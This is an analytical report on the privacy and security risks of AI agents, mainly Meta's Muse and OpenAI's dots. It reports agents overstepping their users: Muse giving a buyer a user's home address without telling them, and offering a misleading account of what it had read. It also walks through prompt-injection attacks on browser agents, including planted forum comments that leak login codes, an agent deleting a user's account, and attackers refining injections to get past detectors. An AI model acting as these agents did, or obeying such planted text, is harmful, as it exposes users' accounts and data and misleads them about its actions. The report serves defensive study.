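TechRadar says that Muse "lied", which may wrongly imply intent, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour without having information about which part of the software supplied a piece of text. Either way, the agent's own account is not good evidence of what it has read. A log that ordinary software writes each time the agent opens a source would be much better evidence, and might have settled the dispute between Aten and Meta.

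### Shared chats in public internet records

In October 2026, the security firm Claroc found the addresses of more than 6,800 shared Muse pages in public internet records. Unlike Aten, these users had chosen to share something, but many probably meant it for only one or two people.

Muse let users share a conversation as a web page that anyone with the link could open. The link contained a random identifier too long to guess, but Muse put that identifier and the conversation's title in the hostname, the part of a web address that names a server. Browsers look up a hostname before they open a page, and some companies keep searchable archives of these lookups for security research. Once a recipient opened a link, its full address could end up in such an archive.

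Claroc opened a few hundred of the pages. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) reports that most were unremarkable, but that others included:

- a marketing company's revenue review, marked for its chief executive
- a small-business owner's loan application
- a property investor's report with addresses, mortgage amounts and income
- notes for a confidential recruitment call with an AI lab, with the name of a contact there and the time of the call
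- a workplace calendar showing when employees would be on holiday

Cornelißen also mentions a to-do list that contained a bank's fraud warning and part of an account number. The recruitment notes and the holiday calendar exposed information about other people who had not shared anything themselves.

The figure of 6,800 is a count of addresses, not leaked secrets. Claroc did not contact the people involved, and some may have been happy for anyone to read their pages. The firm found no evidence of misuse but could not tell whether anyone else had discovered the links. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information*, quotes the researchers as saying they had expected finding the links to take real effort, but "it took one query". He contrasts this with Mark Zuckerberg's assurance at launch that Muse was "built from the ground up for privacy and security".

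Claroc reported the problem through Meta's bug bounty programme on 8 October and published its findings on 18 October. Meta suspended sharing on 20 October, when Ars Technica asked about it. Claroc retried 40 previously open pages that day, and none of them loaded, according to Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026). The suspension seems to have worked, but it came twelve days after Claroc's report, and the timing suggests that publicity sped it up.

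The titles are still in the archives, where Meta can't delete them. A title alone can reveal, for example, that a named bakery is applying for a loan.

Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said the company would "consider changes to how these links can be discovered". Removing the title and identifier from the hostname would fix the flaw Claroc found, but links can leak in other ways. Cornelißen notes that shared Claude conversations turned up in Google's search results in July because people had posted the links publicly. Cornelißen recommends requiring a login, making links expire or letting users revoke them. Requiring a login seems the strongest of these, since a stranger who found the link still couldn't read the page.

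### Pages about people who don't use Muse

Muse can keep notes on Maya even if she doesn't have an account. Tech Times' *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) relays a WIRED report that Muse's internal instructions call for a page on each person in the user's life, with hourly updates. The pages cover relationships, personal history and ways to strengthen the connection. Booth found that Muse maps some people who don't use it.

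According to Walsh's summary of the TIME investigation, Muse records people's interests, disputes, alliances and communication patterns, tries to predict their unstated intentions, and notes which prompts influence each person most effectively. Walsh treats this as surveillance, but an assistant may need some of this information to be useful, for example to remember that two relatives aren't speaking before it suggests a seating plan. The instructions show what Meta wanted Muse to do, but not how complete or accurate the resulting pages are.

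The main complaint is that people who never chose Muse have "no way to opt out" (Krištopaitytė, 2026, *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*). Krištopaitytė notes that Meta's apps have 3.9 billion users whose information could end up in Muse's memory.

Meta says that each user's machine is separate from the others, that it removes identifying information before training, and that users can opt out of that training. These measures may reduce the harm to Maya, but none of them lets her find out whether Tom's Muse has a page about her, correct that page or have it removed.

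Muse updates its page about Maya every hour from Tom's email, messages and feeds, and stores it on the servers of Meta, an advertising company. That makes it different from a diary, where Tom could write that Maya is ill without needing her permission. If dozens of Maya's friends use Muse, Meta may also hold dozens of separate pages about her.

Those pages also create a security risk for Maya. NebuSec's attack reached the memories stored on a user's machine, and a thief who took the ones on Tom's machine would also get what Muse had recorded about his friends. Tom could change his passwords afterwards, but Maya might never learn of the theft.

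An opt-out would be difficult but possible to build. Muse would have to recognise Maya to leave her out, so Meta would need to keep at least her name or account on a list. For Facebook and Instagram, Meta could offer a setting to stop other people's agents from keeping notes on the account holder. This would work less well for email and text messages, where Muse might have only her first name or phone number.

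OpenAI's plugin for Apple Messages raises the same problem. It lets ChatGPT search a user's conversations, and Fortune (2026) observes that only the person who installs it has to approve the access, not the other people in those conversations. OpenAI says that the plugin runs locally by default, reads messages only when the user asks and doesn't automatically upload or index the history. If so, a friend's old message is less exposed to the plugin than to an agent that keeps an hourly profile, though the friend has no more say over the access.

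### Contextual integrity and a friends-only post

Maya shared her news with Tom, so it is hard to say what has gone wrong if privacy just means secrecy. In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different account, called contextual integrity, in which information stays private when it moves in line with the norms of the setting where people shared it. A patient expects a doctor to discuss an illness with a specialist but not with the patient's employer, even though the facts are the same.

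Nissenbaum describes each flow of information by its subject, its sender, its recipient, the type of information and the conditions under which it moves. Changing any of these can break a norm. Here is how they apply to Maya's post:

| | Tom reads the post | Muse reads it for Tom |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Maya | Maya |
| **Sender** | Maya | Tom's agent |
| **Recipient** | Tom and her other friends | Tom, Meta's model and possibly its training systems |
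| **Type of information** | News about her health and job | The same news, combined with what Muse knows from other sources |
| **Conditions** | Friends only, with some expectation of discretion | Tom's settings and Meta's defaults |

Meta already had Maya's post because she published it on Facebook, so the change is smaller than for a text message or email that Meta would not otherwise have received. But she gave Facebook the post to show to her friends. Using it to train a model or fill in a profile for Tom's assistant is a different purpose, even if the same company does it.

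The theory allows some new kinds of flow. Spam filters and translation tools also process what friends write, and few people feel betrayed by them. If Muse summarises Maya's post for Tom and then discards the text, he learns only what she meant him to learn, and there seems little wrong with that. A lasting page that combines the post with her emails is much harder to defend, especially if it also records how best to influence her.

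Norms can be vague, however, and Maya's friends may disagree about them. Norms can also change. If nearly everyone used an agent like Muse, people might come to expect their friends-only posts to end up in several agents. Nissenbaum allows for this by asking whether a new practice serves the purposes of the setting as well as the old one did. If people stopped telling their friends about illnesses because they expected the friends' agents to keep a record, the new practice would fail that test, however common it had become.

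Contextual integrity also helps explain a mistake that Freedom of the Press Foundation describes. A user asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a poor price and gave the buyer the user's home address, but did not tell the user that the buyer was coming. The buyer drove for half an hour and left angry, without the keyboard. Sellers often give buyers their address, so neither the information nor the recipient was unusual, but a seller normally decides when to share it and knows that someone is coming.

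For friends' posts, Meta could follow the original norms more closely by labelling each note Muse makes from a post with that post's audience. Muse could then use a friends-only post to answer Tom's question but keep it out of training data, shared pages and messages to other people. Ordinary software would have to enforce the label and preserve it when Muse summarised the note or combined it with others.

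## OpenAI dots and logins approved once

Jason Aten complained that Muse had read messages he never agreed to share. With OpenAI's dots, a user can agree to every step and still not know what they have allowed, because a login they approved once may stay open for weeks without anyone monitoring it.

Dots are agents inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. Each dot runs on the GPT-6 Astra model and has its own computer in the cloud. OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026 for some of its more expensive plans. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told her the company started small because dots need a lot of computing power and because a limited release would help OpenAI and its users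 learn how people use them.

On 2 December OpenAI opened dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers and let dots sign in to websites with saved passwords. In September, dots were off by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, but OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says they are now on by default. An employee may therefore have access to a dot even though nobody at the company decided to turn dots on.

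### The controls around a dot

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists several protections, including a protected workspace for each dot, Custom Rules where users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. Brave had recommended this kind of check after its attack on Comet.

The protection Custom Rules give a user depends on whether they are what Zenity calls hard or soft boundaries. A prompt injection might override a rule against posting on social media if the rule is only more text in the model's input. The separate check could also fail if it relies on a second model that reads the same planted text.

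A dot visits websites through the cloud browser, which keeps its logins separate from those on the user's device. The browser keeps working after the user closes their computer, but pauses when it needs information, a login or a confirmation. A request made while the user is asleep therefore has to wait, which is safer than treating no response as approval.

OpenAI offers three settings for opening websites:

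- **Always ask**, the default, sends the user every request to open a new website.
- **Auto approve** lets ChatGPT check the address and pause only if it seems unsafe.
- **Always allow** gives access to every website. OpenAI says it does not recommend this.

The choice matters most when planted text sends the agent to a site the attacker controls, as the comment on X did in Zenity's attacks on Atlas. A dot set to "Always ask" should stop and show its user the unfamiliar address, while one set to "Always allow" would open the page. "Auto approve" would help only if ChatGPT detected something wrong with the address.

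All three settings do little against hostile text on a site the user has already approved. Brave's planted comment was on an ordinary Reddit page, and the attacker collected the stolen login code from the same page. Someone whose dot watches Reddit has already approved that site, and if they have approved Gmail too, most of that attack would involve no new website.

Users can also allow or block individual sites, and these choices override the general setting. Blocking a bank or an email provider is probably the most dependable control here because it doesn't require a model to recognise an attack, which is also why Zenity liked Comet's list of blocked sites.

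"Always ask" is stricter for connected apps, which OpenAI recommends over the browser when an app can do the task. With an app, OpenAI says, ChatGPT asks before it reads information or makes changes, while the "Allow read actions" setting lets it read without asking. In the cloud browser, "Always ask" covers only new websites. A person who has used the app setting could easily assume that a dot will ask each time it reads their feed.

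### A login from approval to expiry

Suppose Tom asks a dot to watch his neighbourhood's online forum, which only members can read. The dot first asks to open the site. When it reaches the login page, it pauses and asks him to sign in.

Tom can type his password into a form that ChatGPT shows him. Before the form appears, a separate model looks for signs of phishing, and Tom can check the site's address and inspect the live page. Since 2 December he can also use a saved login from ChatGPT's password manager, a connected 1Password vault or his phone's password manager. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), from a security news and help site, describes the 1Password route, in which Tom picks the login in 1Password, checks the website address there and approves it. OpenAI says of this route: "Your password isn't shown to the AI model."

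The dot then stays signed in until the session expires, so it can return to the forum the next day or the next week without asking Tom to log in again.

This arrangement protects Tom's password well, so an attacker who hijacks the dot can't try the password on his other accounts. Tom also approves the login in 1Password, where a hijacked dot can't reword the request. In Zenity's attack on Comet, an unlocked 1Password extension gave the agent access to the user's whole vault. That looks much harder with a dot, because its browser doesn't use the extensions in Tom's own browser and he approves one login at a time.

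OpenAI warns that the protection doesn't cover a password that Tom pastes into the chat or puts in a document. Xcelcor found no published list of the websites that saved logins work on, and no help page for ChatGPT's password manager, so it couldn't tell readers how to remove a login saved there.

The open session still lets the dot do most of what Tom can do on the forum, such as read private messages and post under his name. The website sets how long the session lasts. If the forum keeps people signed in for 30 days and the dot checks it every half hour, Tom's one approval covers 1,440 visits.

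The sessions also make Tom's ChatGPT account more valuable to a thief. OpenAI lets users take control of the cloud browser from a phone or computer. Anyone who broke into Tom's ChatGPT account could probably do the same and use every site where the dot was signed in. A second factor on that account now protects his accounts on those sites as well as his old conversations. In September OpenAI added a security history, which shows recent sign-ins and changes to security settings and could help Tom spot an intruder.

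To sign the dot out, Tom has to clear the forum's cookies in ChatGPT's cloud browser settings. Disconnecting 1Password is a separate step and probably won't end a session that is already open. Notebookcheck says users cannot sign the agent out from the website itself. That may be too strong, because many sites let users sign out on all devices, which should include the dot's browser.

### Actions that need another approval

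Permission to open a site does not give a dot permission to do everything there. In this respect, OpenAI's design is more cautious than the "Act without asking" mode in Claude for Chrome. OpenAI's rules, as its help page and Xcelcor describe them, come to this:

| What the dot wants to do | What the user has to do |
|---|---|
| Open a new website | Approve it under "Always ask", or under "Auto approve" if the address seems unsafe |
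| Sign in with a saved login | Approve it once, then again after the session ends |
| Read more pages on an approved site | Nothing |
| Make a booking or payment, or take another step that is hard to reverse or creates a financial, legal or account commitment | Confirm it |
| Change a password or transfer money | Take over and do it by hand |

Plus and Pro subscribers in the US can approve purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026).

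Requiring users to perform the last group of actions themselves is a strong rule if software enforces it. It would have interrupted Zenity's second attack on 1Password, in which Comet changed the account's password. For the group before it, OpenAI says ChatGPT will ask for confirmation in chat before it acts. But if a model decides which actions belong in that group, it could misjudge one. Atlas also had a limit on purchases, but Zenity's order went through by a route the limit didn't cover.

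The rules also protect better against financial harm than against loss of privacy, because a leak can consist entirely of small steps that look harmless. In Brave's demonstration, Comet read an email and posted a reply on Reddit. Together these steps gave strangers a working login code, though neither was a payment, a booking or a password change. A dot would stop before the reply only if it recognised that a public post can be hard to reverse. Asking before every post would be safer, and it would rarely interrupt the user of an agent that watches a feed, since such an agent seldom has a reason to post.

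### What a user can foresee

When Tom approves the login, he knows which site the dot will visit and what he wants it to do there, but he can't know what his neighbours, or a stranger who joins later, will write. So although it is reasonable for him to approve the forum, his approval is a poor judgment of its future posts, where a prompt injection would appear.

Tom can, however, decide in advance what the dot may do in response to what it reads. If he never wants it to post or send messages, he can rule out those actions without predicting what will appear on the forum, including an attack. Limits on actions are therefore better suited to advance consent than access to a changing page.

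Approving logins separately also makes it hard to see how they combine. The forum may be the first site Tom approves, followed by his email, a shop, a photo service and a work calendar. Each request seems sensible when it appears. But an agent can carry information from any of these sites to any other, so with $n$ logged-in sites the number of possible routes is

$$n(n-1)$$

Four sites have 12 routes between them, and five have 20. When Tom approves the fifth site, he sees one web address, but his approval adds eight routes, including one from his work calendar to a forum that strangers read. Adding email to a dot that already watches a feed can complete the lethal trifecta, and a useful approval prompt would display that warning. It could also list the other accounts the dot has open, with a suggestion to close one first.

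The content that reaches an agent may also change after the user sets it up. When OpenAI added texting in October, it let each dot exchange texts only with its owner. Keverenge reports that dots will soon get their own email addresses. If anyone can write to those addresses, strangers will be able to send text to a dot without waiting for it to visit a page. OpenAI could avoid much of this risk by accepting mail only from senders the owner has approved, although an approved sender could still forward or quote a hostile message.

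Strangers may also affect when an agent runs. Since September, ChatGPT has been able to start an automation when something changes in a connected app, such as a new message in a channel. This is more efficient than checking every half hour, but anyone who can post in the channel can also start the agent.

### Whether people read the prompts

Asking the user for approval just before the agent acts avoids part of this problem, because the user sees a specific payment or message instead of guessing what the agent might do later. This works only if the user reads and understands the request.

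Anthropic's test of developers who were using its coding agent is the most direct evidence so far, and it is discouraging. Its figures also give an estimate of how much a person adds to an automatic check. The automatic reviewer would have missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and 86.4% of the developers did not refuse theirs. If a person sees whatever the reviewer misses, and their mistakes are independent of the reviewer's, the share that gets past both is

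$$0.11 \times 0.864 \approx 0.095$$

The person reduces misses from 11% to 9.5%. The real benefit may be even smaller, because people probably refuse the most obvious attacks, which the reviewer would tend to catch anyway.

The result doesn't prove that fatigue was the cause. Some of the developers may have stopped reading the prompts, while others may have read the command and misjudged it or trusted Claude. Showing fewer prompts would help with fatigue, but developers who misjudged the command would need a different remedy.

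Dots may also do better than this estimate suggests for some actions. Even a developer can find a computer command hard to understand, but most people know whether they want to pay $900 for a television. OpenAI's decision to concentrate confirmations on payments, bookings and other commitments therefore makes sense. But the user still needs accurate information. In Zenity's attack through Claude for Chrome, a user approved a plan that left out what the agent would do with the files in Google Drive. A payment request should take the seller, the amount and the delivery address from the shop's page or the payment system, not from the dot's description.

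Requests to open websites are easier to approve without thinking. One of OpenAI's examples is a dot that looks for apartments across several websites. Under "Always ask", a search of twenty sites could produce twenty requests, nearly all of them harmless. A user who tires of these may switch to "Always allow", which would also apply to the dot's other work, including any feed it reads. "Auto approve" seems a better compromise. Allowing the twenty sites individually would be safer, but few people are likely to do it.

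Unattended work could make it harder for users to review requests carefully. A dot that pauses overnight may have several approval requests waiting by morning, when the user wants to clear them quickly and no longer remembers the details of each task. Grouping related requests would save time, but it could also make a bad one easier to miss.

The Activity view, which OpenAI added on 2 December, gives the user another chance to notice a problem. It lists what a dot is doing and has done, and selecting a task shows each step. Xcelcor recommends opening it once a week. A weekly check could reveal an unwanted change that is still in place, such as a new delivery address, and help the user start tracing the cause. It is too infrequent to stop someone from using a stolen login code, which may work for only a few minutes. A dot that runs every half hour would also complete 336 rounds in a week,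 and few people will read them all. The view would be more useful if it listed unusual steps first, such as a visit to a new site or a message to a new person.

### Memories the user cannot delete

Users can inspect a dot's actions much more easily than its memory. OpenAI, as quoted by Xcelcor, says that people "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories". The dot and ChatGPT share memories. Turning off ChatGPT's Memory setting stops the sharing, but the dot keeps the memories it already has.

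The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* describes a system called Dreaming, which uses past conversations to update ChatGPT's profile of the user automatically. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI says the summary may leave out some details and sources that the memory can draw on.

This matters for privacy even if Tom never gives his dot a login. People tell ChatGPT about their health, money and families, and some of that may be in the shared memory when the dot opens a stranger's page. Signing the dot out of every website would not remove its access to that information.

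It also makes a false or malicious note harder to remove. Suppose a forum post leads the dot to remember the wrong phone number for Tom's bank. An OpenClaw owner could open the memory files and correct the number. Tom can ask the dot to correct it, but he can't check the note afterwards. If sharing is on, the wrong number might also appear in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, where he would have even less reason to connect it with the forum.

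OpenAI could fix much of this by letting people see each memory with its source and date, and delete it. Until then, turning off Memory before creating a dot seems safer for people who mainly want the dot to watch public pages. A dot that helps with family plans or a long project would be much less useful without those memories.

### Choosing which accounts to connect

The case for accepting some of these risks is that much routine work happens behind logins. MacStories describes spending far too much time each week clicking through logged-in sites to check analytics and new sponsor bookings for its podcasts. OpenAI suggests a dot could notice that a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper, look up the shop's price-match policy and request a refund once the user approves. Few people would check the price every day themselves, and an agent that needed a new login each time would be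 little help.

OpenAI also lets users pause a dot, clear its logins or block a site. However, it says its defences against prompt injection "do not eliminate" the risk of an unwanted action. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise people to avoid agentic browsers for now, while Xcelcor suggests starting with a site where a mistake would do little harm and leaving the bank for later.

Xcelcor's advice seems more reasonable for many uses, but the damage a mistake could do on the site itself is only part of the risk. If the dot is also signed in to Tom's email, a neighbourhood forum is one of the riskier sites he could choose, because anyone who joins can post instructions that the dot will read. This is true even though a bad post on the forum would do little damage. An electricity account contains more sensitive information, but almost all the text there comes from the supplier, so a dot that checks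 it for a price rise will rarely encounter a stranger's instructions.

Much of the convenience that MacStories and OpenAI describe comes from pages of this second kind. Users can get a good deal of it while keeping feeds and inboxes out of the same browser. If Tom still wants a daily summary of the forum, he could give the dot only that login, turn off Memory before he starts, and keep "Always ask" on so it has to stop before following a link to a new site.

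## How often malicious instructions appear and succeed

The risk to Tom's dot on the forum depends on how often it encounters prompt injections and how often those injections succeed. The demonstrations by Brave, Zenity and LayerX didn't measure either rate, because the researchers planted the injections themselves and published no success rates. Other researchers have since measured both, but none determined how common injections are in a private feed.

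The encounter rate is the share of posts or pages that carry an injection, and it depends mostly on what attackers do and where the agent reads. The attack success rate is the share of attempted injections that make an agent do what the attacker wanted, and it depends mostly on the model, its defences and the attacker's skill. An agent with a high attack success rate may be fairly safe on pages where strangers can't write, while one with a very low rate may still follow an injected instruction if it reads enough hostile text.

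### Injections on the public web

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections and found matches on 20,350 pages. Many of these pages only discussed injections, as a tutorial or news article might, so two reviewers sorted the matches using automatic grouping and manual inspection. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in every 124,000 searched.

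The researchers call this a lower bound. A search for known English phrases misses injections in other languages, in unusual wording or inside images.

Most of what they found posed little danger to anyone's accounts. Website operators had written 80.6% of the injections, often to interfere with programs that copy their pages. The researchers then added data from two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387 injections, and sorted them by aim. Only 13 were meant to extract data. The largest group, 8,894, was meant to disrupt the AI system, mainly by making it produce nonsense. About 4,100 were meant to stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material, 3,100 to reveal whether a visitor was an AI, and 1,500 to promote a product, a source or a person.

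Users had posted 220 of the Common Crawl injections, in places such as forum and blog comments. These were on 127 of the 1.2 billion pages searched, or about one in 9.4 million. An agent that reads a feed is mainly exposed to user-posted text, but this rate is a poor guide to its risk. Many of the pages searched don't allow comments, so the rate among pages that do must be higher. Common Crawl also contains little from social media feeds and other places that require a login.

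Google searched several editions of the same archive and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It judged most of them unsophisticated and saw few signs that attackers were using the more advanced methods researchers had published. Google also excluded social media, which it plans to study separately.

### Injections that a working agent met

*BrowseSafe++*, by researchers at Perplexity and two universities, comes closer to everyday use because it starts with pages that a deployed browser agent had read. Between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026, a classifier flagged about 603,000 pages as possible injections, and the researchers added a daily sample of pages that matched simple text patterns. After removing duplicates, they had 1.09 million suspicious pages.

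Three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then checked each suspicious page twice for an instruction meant to redirect an agent. At least four of the six checks had to find one for the page to count, and 58,036 pages, or 5.3% of the suspicious ones, met that threshold.

The 5.3% is a share of pages that had already raised suspicion, not of all pages. The researchers do not say how many pages the agent read in total, so their data can't provide an encounter rate. The data do show that agents encounter injections during ordinary work, on an average of about 150 different confirmed pages a day. The real number of encounters was probably higher, since several users' agents may have read the same page and the researchers limited the size of the daily sample.

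### Security firms' counts

Security firms have also published counts, and the highest comes from Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). Detections of long malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of the prompts the firm observed in May. That is more than a thousand times the share of pages that Khodayari and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Check Point's figure is a share of inputs to AI models, not of posts or web pages, and it relies on detections by the firm's own security product. The firm treats length as a sign of indirect injection because such texts tend to be longer, which is reasonable but not direct evidence. Its customers may also differ from ordinary users.

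*Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 22 techniques that attackers used on live websites. Some of its cases are more worrying than the typical injection in Common Crawl. One page advertised a scam product and contained hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. Other pages tried to make an agent donate money, buy running shoes or send $5,000 to the attacker. However, Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one on the ad reviewer had worked on a system in use.

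Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten verified examples from live sites, whose aims include fraud and stealing access keys. Like Unit 42's cases, these examples show what some attackers want, but not how often an agent would encounter such attacks.

| Source | What it counted | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 9,676 pages with injections | 1.2 billion public web addresses |
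| *BrowseSafe++* | 58,036 pages with injections | 1.09 million suspicious pages that an agent had read |
| Check Point Research | Long malicious texts, approaching 1% in May 2026 | Prompts that its product observed |
| Unit 42 | 22 techniques and a set of cases | No total, so no rate |

All four sources suggest that attackers are at least experimenting, and Google and Check Point found an increase in 2026. But only the first row gives a share of pages, and those pages are mostly unlike a feed.

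### Attacks on a simulated forum

Whether an injection succeeds once an agent reads it depends heavily on how much work the attacker put into it. In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that searches for injections that work against a particular agent and revises the ones that fail. They tested it on private copies of a code-hosting site, a forum, a marketplace and a database tool, so no real accounts were at risk.

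The system found 44 end-to-end attacks in 100 runs, counting only those in which the agent adopted the attacker's goal and completed it. Three of them crossed from one application to another. In one, an agent assigned to manage issues on the code-hosting site logged in to the forum and deleted the user's account there.

The forum tests are the closest to a feed agent's work. The agent had to browse posts on a Reddit-like site and reply to some of them. Across three models, 26 of 45 attacks succeeded. The agent gave the user's password to the attacker in 10 of 15 attempts, posted a scam link in 8 of 15 and deleted the user's account in 8 of 15.

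The text's location also mattered, and replies to existing posts worked best. When the system created new posts, other posts usually buried them before the agent reached them. An attacker who can write on a forum therefore can't be sure that a particular agent will read the text, although a comment under a popular post, like the one Zenity used on X, has a better chance.

The 58% success rate on the forum is less alarming than it looks because it reflects a determined attacker and older models. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL, all well behind the models companies now use in their agents. GPT-4o's own rate was also lower than the total. It took up the attacker's goal in 12 of its 15 forum runs but completed it in only 7, because it often went back to the user's task partway through.

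Syros and colleagues also measured how much the tailoring helped. They reran texts that had already worked, ten times for each of three applications, and these succeeded 86.7% of the time. A fixed text from WASP, an earlier set of tests for web agents, succeeded 20% of the time overall and never on the forum. The comparison favours the tailored texts, since the researchers chose goals for which they had confirmed attacks. Even so, it suggests that an attacker who prepares carefully can succeed several times as often as one who copies an existing text. The preparation was also quick. One representative successful run took about 15 minutes, and more than a third of that was spent setting up the test websites.

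### One attempt and sixty-four attempts

For more recent models, the best figures in this group of studies come from an adaptive test in BrowseSafe++, which gave agents 1,024 tasks on pages containing injections. Each attack began with the injected text already on the page. If it failed, other models revised the text based on what the agent had done and tried again, up to 64 times.

For comparison, the last column below shows what the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts would be if the attempts were independent and each had the same chance of success as the first, $p$. The formula is $1-(1-p)^{64}$.

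| Model | Original text, one attempt | Success within 64 attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 2.93% | 92.87% | 85% |

More attempts give the attacker more chances to succeed, even if nothing else changes. But the observed rates differ from the last column because of two opposing effects. A model that resists one injection on a task will often resist a similar one on the same task, so repeated attempts may achieve less than independent ones would. This may be why Sonnet 5 did much better than 73%. The attacker also learned from each failure and changed the text, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. That effect seems to have been stronger for GPT-5.5.

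The ranking of the models also changes. GPT-5.5 looked safest after one attempt, failing on only 5 of the 1,024 tasks, but Sonnet 5 resisted repeated attempts much better. A company that publishes only a single-attempt rate can therefore mislead readers, even if the number is accurate.

Some of these attacks succeeded just by changing the agent's answer, such as by distorting a summary. When the attacker's goal was to change something in an application, the 64-attempt success rates fell to 7.90% for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5, but stayed at 83.51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are more relevant to someone worried about deleted files or unwanted messages, but the overall rates also matter to people who rely on an agent's summaries.

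For posts in a feed, the single-attempt rate is a reasonable guide to how often injections copied from elsewhere succeed. A well-prepared attacker could do considerably better. They usually can't see how a stranger's agent reacted to a post, so they can't revise it 64 times against that agent, but they can test the text on their own account with the same product before posting it. They probably would not reach the full 64-attempt rate, because each injection in that test was revised for one known task and page, and a stranger's task is hard to guess.

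The definition of success can matter as much as the number of attempts. In another BrowseSafe++ test, a separate model judged whether each agent had followed the injection on the page. On 19.74% of all pages with valid results, Sonnet 5 followed an injection that it recognised as an attack when asked separately. GPT-5.5 did so on 1.97%. The 2.05% for Sonnet 5 in the table comes from a smaller set of tasks and a stricter check of whether the agent had met the attacker's whole goal, so both results may be right.

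Khodayari and colleagues provide a check on the single-attempt figures. They asked 13 models to summarise web pages containing 100 of the injections they had found. Proprietary models followed the injection in 5 of 800 runs, or 0.6%, and small open models did so in 4.2% of runs. In the BrowseSafe++ adaptive test, the original texts succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks across the seven models. Because two teams using different methods found similar rates, roughly 1% is a fair guess for a capable model facing the sort of injection now common on the public web.

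It is less clear how the newest agents would do against a persistent attacker. BrowseSafe++ used GPT-6 Astra, the model behind OpenAI's dots, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in its other tests, but not in its adaptive one. The adaptive test also left out the checks that the products add around their models.

### How much a detector helps

One such check is a separate model that inspects each page for injections. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small detectors that read both the page's code and a screenshot while the agent works. They tested the detectors on attacks planted in shopping, travel, news, messaging and email sites. Without a detector, the attacks succeeded 33.7% of the time against an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 77.0% of the time against one running on Gemini 2.0 Pro, but none succeeded with either detector.

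A defense that stops every attack in a fixed set can still miss others. When the researchers let an automated attacker revise each attack up to ten times, 5.6% of the samples got past the smaller detector and 3.1% got past the larger one. These figures cover the detector alone, and an agent might still have ignored some of the injections. But the researchers had used the same attacker in training, which probably made it easier to stop. When they tried a different automated attacker on text-only tasks, about 3% of its attacks got through, so the result seems fairly robust.

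Scores like these do not always carry over to new tests. Perplexity's original BrowseSafe detector did well in its own evaluation but caught only 19.4% of the attacks in a test designed by Cao and colleagues. Some of those attacks appeared only in screenshots, which the detector can't read, and researchers tend to test for the problems their own system addresses. Users can't tell which test more closely resembles their own feed.

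Detectors also raise false alarms. Cao and colleagues ran their detectors on 802 ordinary tasks and assumed every page was harmless. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged between 0.20% and 0.35% of the agents' steps. On a Reddit-style forum, the rate ranged from 0.28% to 1.84%, depending on the detector and the agent's model. These rates are much lower than those of the general-purpose models in BrowseSafe++, some of which flagged more than a fifth of harmless pages.

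### A hypothetical year of reading

The encounter rate and the success rate can be combined into a yearly risk. The following inputs are invented for illustration and do not describe any real feed. Suppose an agent reads 2,000 posts a day, one post in 100,000 is malicious, and 1% of the malicious posts succeed. The agent reads 730,000 posts in a year and meets about 7.3 malicious ones. If each has an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one success is

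$$1-0.99^{7.3} \approx 0.07$$

That is about 7%, or about 71,000 people a year among a million users with the same habits.

The earlier example of an agent that reads 72,000 posts a month gave a much higher risk because its assumed rate of successful injections was one per 100,000 posts, compared with one per ten million here.

Little is known about the inputs, so seeing how the answer changes with them is more useful than the 7% alone. The next table shows the approximate chance of at least one success in a year as the other inputs vary, with posts held at 2,000 a day.

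| Share of posts that are malicious | 0.1% succeed | 1% succeed | 30% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 million | Under 0.01% | 0.07% | 2% |
| One in 100,000 | 0.7% | 7% | 89% |
| One in 1,000 | 52% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Each cell in the table could apply to some users. The injection rate in the top row is close to the share of Common Crawl pages that contain an injection posted by a user. The rate in the bottom row is lower than in Moltbook's first weeks, when roughly 1% to 3% of posts contained injections. The right-hand column is about the rate at which attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded within 64 attempts, so it represents a feed where every attacker is well prepared. That seems unlikely at present because most injections on the public web are crude.

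A detector that stopped 95% of the successful attacks would reduce the 7% to about 0.4%, or about 3,600 people in a million. It would also raise far more false alarms than real ones. If the agent saw 20 posts at each step, it would need 36,500 steps to read a year's posts. At the false-alarm rates that Cao and colleagues measured on their forum, the detector would raise about 100 to 670 false alarms a year, compared with seven real injections.

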